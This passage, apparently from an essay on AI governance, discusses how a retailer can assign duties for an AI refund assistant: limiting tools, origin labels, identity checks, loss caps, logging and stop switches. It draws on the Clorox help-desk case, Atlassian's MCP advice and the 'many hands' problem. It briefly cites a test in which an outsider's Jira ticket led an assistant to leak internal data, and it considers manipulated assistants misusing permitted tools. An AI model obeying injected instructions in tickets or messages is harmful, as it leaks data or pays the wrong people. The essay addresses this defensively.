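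The contract capped damages, but the cap had exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage. The court treated password resets as a critical security function rather than routine administration. Suppliers of inbox assistants may therefore have a poor defence in saying that their product only handles tickets, if one kind of ticket changes who can log in.

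If the allegations are true, the last-check principle points clearly to Cognizant, whose worker only had to ask a question. The cheapest-prevention principle does too, at least for the first call. But Clorox gave the desk the power to reset passwords, and its fallback procedure was weak. Outsiders can often find a manager's name online, and usernames aren't very secret. The procedure also left the warning emails to the worker, who might already have been deceived. Automatic emails could have alerted the real employee after the first reset.

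Clorox and Cognizant had a list of duties, but they still disagree about what it covered. Clorox treats checking a caller's identity as central to the job, while Cognizant describes the job as narrow and security as someone else's responsibility. The retailer's support and payments teams could easily have the same dispute if the only duty listed for support is "handles refund requests". An entry such as "support authenticates the sender before the assistant reads the message" leaves less room for disagreement.

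### What Atlassian leaves to its customers

Software vendors often write the list themselves. Cato's test against Jira, in which an outsider's ticket led an engineer's assistant to leak internal data, used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect the assistant to Atlassian's products. In a note to customers, Atlassian calls the use of such connections "a customer-elected action" and suggests four precautions:

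- giving the AI only the access and tools it needs;
- requiring a person's approval before it changes anything;
- vetting every source of tools, fixing the version in use and watching for unexpected changes;
- logging all of the AI's actions and looking for anomalies.

All four are good advice, and the customer would carry out every one of them. Part of this is fair, because Atlassian doesn't choose the customer's assistant and can't know which of the customer's documents are sensitive. But Atlassian supplies its own MCP server and controls how tickets reach an assistant. It could label tickets from outsiders once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to build the label separately. Under Calabresi's test, Atlassian would have that duty.

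A small operator can manage some of the four precautions more easily than others. A shop with five employees and ten refund requests a day would need 20 minutes a day to approve them all at two minutes each, so human review is easier there than at the retailer with 200 requests. Limiting the assistant's access is also manageable if the vendor offers clear settings. But probably nobody at the shop can inspect a tool's code or recognise an anomaly in a log. The shop could avoid most of that work by using only the vendor's own tools and not letting the assistant pay anyone.

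CoSAI's programme is out of reach for such a shop. It requires 30 days of assessment, then 90 days of implementation and a year of further development. Its model governance committee has six members, an executive sponsor and five leads, while the shop has only five employees. For the more independent agents, CoSAI also calls for a test of the stop switch every month or after each deployment. The shop can run that test with a £1 refund on a test order.

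Many small companies pay an outside firm to run their IT. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes clients who assume this firm also carries the risks of their AI tools. The firm may assume the client carries them. These companies should ask their IT firm to confirm in writing which duties it accepts, because a vendor's note addressed to "customers" leaves unclear which of the two must act on it.

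### A list for the retailer

The retailer can use Calabresi's test to write its list, then apply the list after a loss. It needs only a reasonable judgement of which team can do each job with the least effort, not exact costs. Responsibility for anything the list omits can fall to whoever granted the authority, which gives the head of support a reason to look for omissions before she signs.

| Duty | Best placed | Why |
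|---|---|---|
| Limiting tools | Operator | Support connects the assistant and knows which tasks it needs to do. |
| Preserving origin labels | Operator | Support's mail software knows who sent each message. Later systems can only pass that on. |
| Verifying identity | Workflow owner | Payments holds the original card, and the team running customer accounts holds the contact details on file. |
| Capping loss | Workflow owner | A cap in the payment system holds whatever the model concludes. |
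| Logging | Workflow owner | The payment system can refuse any request that arrives without a complete record. |
| Stopping the system | Workflow owner | Payments can reject the assistant's login even if the assistant's own off switch fails. |
| Reimbursing | Operator | Support already deals with the customer and can repay her without waiting for an investigation. |

Giving a duty to one team doesn't excuse the other from helping. Support still has to authenticate senders and supply its half of the log, and the manager on duty in either team can order a stop. But if the stop fails, payments has to explain why. The workflow owner is responsible for identity partly because the Instagram and ServiceNow failures both occurred in the systems behind the assistant.

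Giving the assistant written instructions doesn't fulfil the duty to limit its tools. The limits must be enforced outside the assistant, as a post on the AWS security blog argues. Even then, a manipulated assistant can misuse whatever the limits permit, so the support team has to decide whether it needs a refund tool at all.

Support should repay the customer immediately from a shared fund, because she doesn't care which team was at fault. The retailer can then charge the loss to the team that neglected its duty, or split it if both did, so that each team still has a reason to prevent future losses.

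### What the logs must show

Clorox can quote the help desk's words because somebody recorded the calls. An assistant leaves no comparable record unless the retailer decides in advance what to keep. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* points out that without full records, its calculation can only identify the parties involved. The retailer already knows that support, payments and a vendor were involved, but it needs to know what each one did.

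CoSAI's list for agents is a good basis. It covers the agent's identity and session, each tool call with its values, messages between agents, human overrides, attempts to cross a boundary and, where available, the model's reasoning. The retailer should treat that reasoning as a record of what the model wrote, since it may not explain why the refund was actually made.

But these entries wouldn't fully distinguish the four ways of losing the £420. For that, the logs must also show:

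- for the "approved" field, which account wrote the yes, when, and what source the value came from;
- for the borrowed login, which program and machine used it, so that the supervisor can show it wasn't her;
- for the changed default, the settings before and after the update, and any notice the vendor sent;
- for the clerk's approval, exactly what her screen displayed and whether she could open the email.

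The last item is easy to overlook. A typical approval log contains a name, a time and the word "approved", which is enough to blame the clerk but not to defend her. Saving a copy of the screen takes very little effort.

The records in each system also have to be linked to the same case. The support team's system may identify the case by an email number, the ticketing system by a ticket number and the payment system by an order number. If the same order has had two refund requests, nobody may be able to tell afterwards which email led to which payment. The mail software should assign one case number when the message arrives, and every later system should copy it. The payments team can enforce this by rejecting requests that have no case number.

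Neither team should be able to edit the combined record, because each may want it to show that the other was at fault. A separate store would be enough, provided both systems can add entries and neither can delete them. The retailer's security team could run it and set when entries expire.

### Many hands

Even a good list of responsibilities can leave nobody accountable for a failure. Suppose support labels the £420 claim as an outsider's, and payments checks every label it receives, but a connector maintained by a third team drops the labels when it copies tickets between systems. Support and payments have both done what the list required. The connector's maintainers weren't on the list and hadn't been told that the labels mattered.

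In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it may be hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and described three more obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. The retailer could face all three if the connector's maintainers called the missing labels a bug, support blamed the model, and the vendor pointed to its liability cap.

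AI agents may make the problem worse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on Nissenbaum's paper to warn that responsibility for autonomous agents could become too diffuse to have any force. *Agents of Chaos* finds it especially hard to attribute responsibility cleanly when agents trigger one another's actions. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends allocating accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident. That would have helped with the writable field but not with the connector, because the people who wrote the list didn't think of it.

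The best answer is to name one owner for each outcome, as well as assigning the duties. The head of payments, for example, could be accountable for ensuring that refunds go only to people entitled to them. When the connector drops the labels, she has to explain what happened and get it repaired, even though another team maintains it. Her role is narrower than that of the Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner, who answers for everything the agent does. The assistant's owner might reasonably say that the assistant behaved well and the connector failed, but that wouldn't excuse the head of payments, because the £420 went to the wrong person.

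She could meet her target by refusing nearly every refund, so someone else has to be responsible for making sure customers promptly get the money the retailer owes them. The head of support is the obvious choice, since angry customers write to her team. The two will disagree about the refund cap, and finance can settle it, but an open disagreement is much better than leaving a responsibility that neither of them has been assigned.

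Thompson would probably have objected to this arrangement. He criticised holding the most senior official responsible for whatever subordinates do, because that official may have known nothing and the people who contributed escape notice. He proposed judging each person by what they did and could have known. He is right about blame, so if the head of payments had no way of knowing about the connector, the retailer shouldn't discipline her for the missing labels. It may find in the logs that an engineer ignored an error message for weeks.

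The head of payments can be accountable for an outcome without deserving blame for it. The retailer needs someone who stays accountable even if her own team did its job. In return, she needs the power to inspect the connector, demand changes to it and stop refunds until it works. Without that power, she would answer for refunds she couldn't control, much like the clerk with the summary on her screen.
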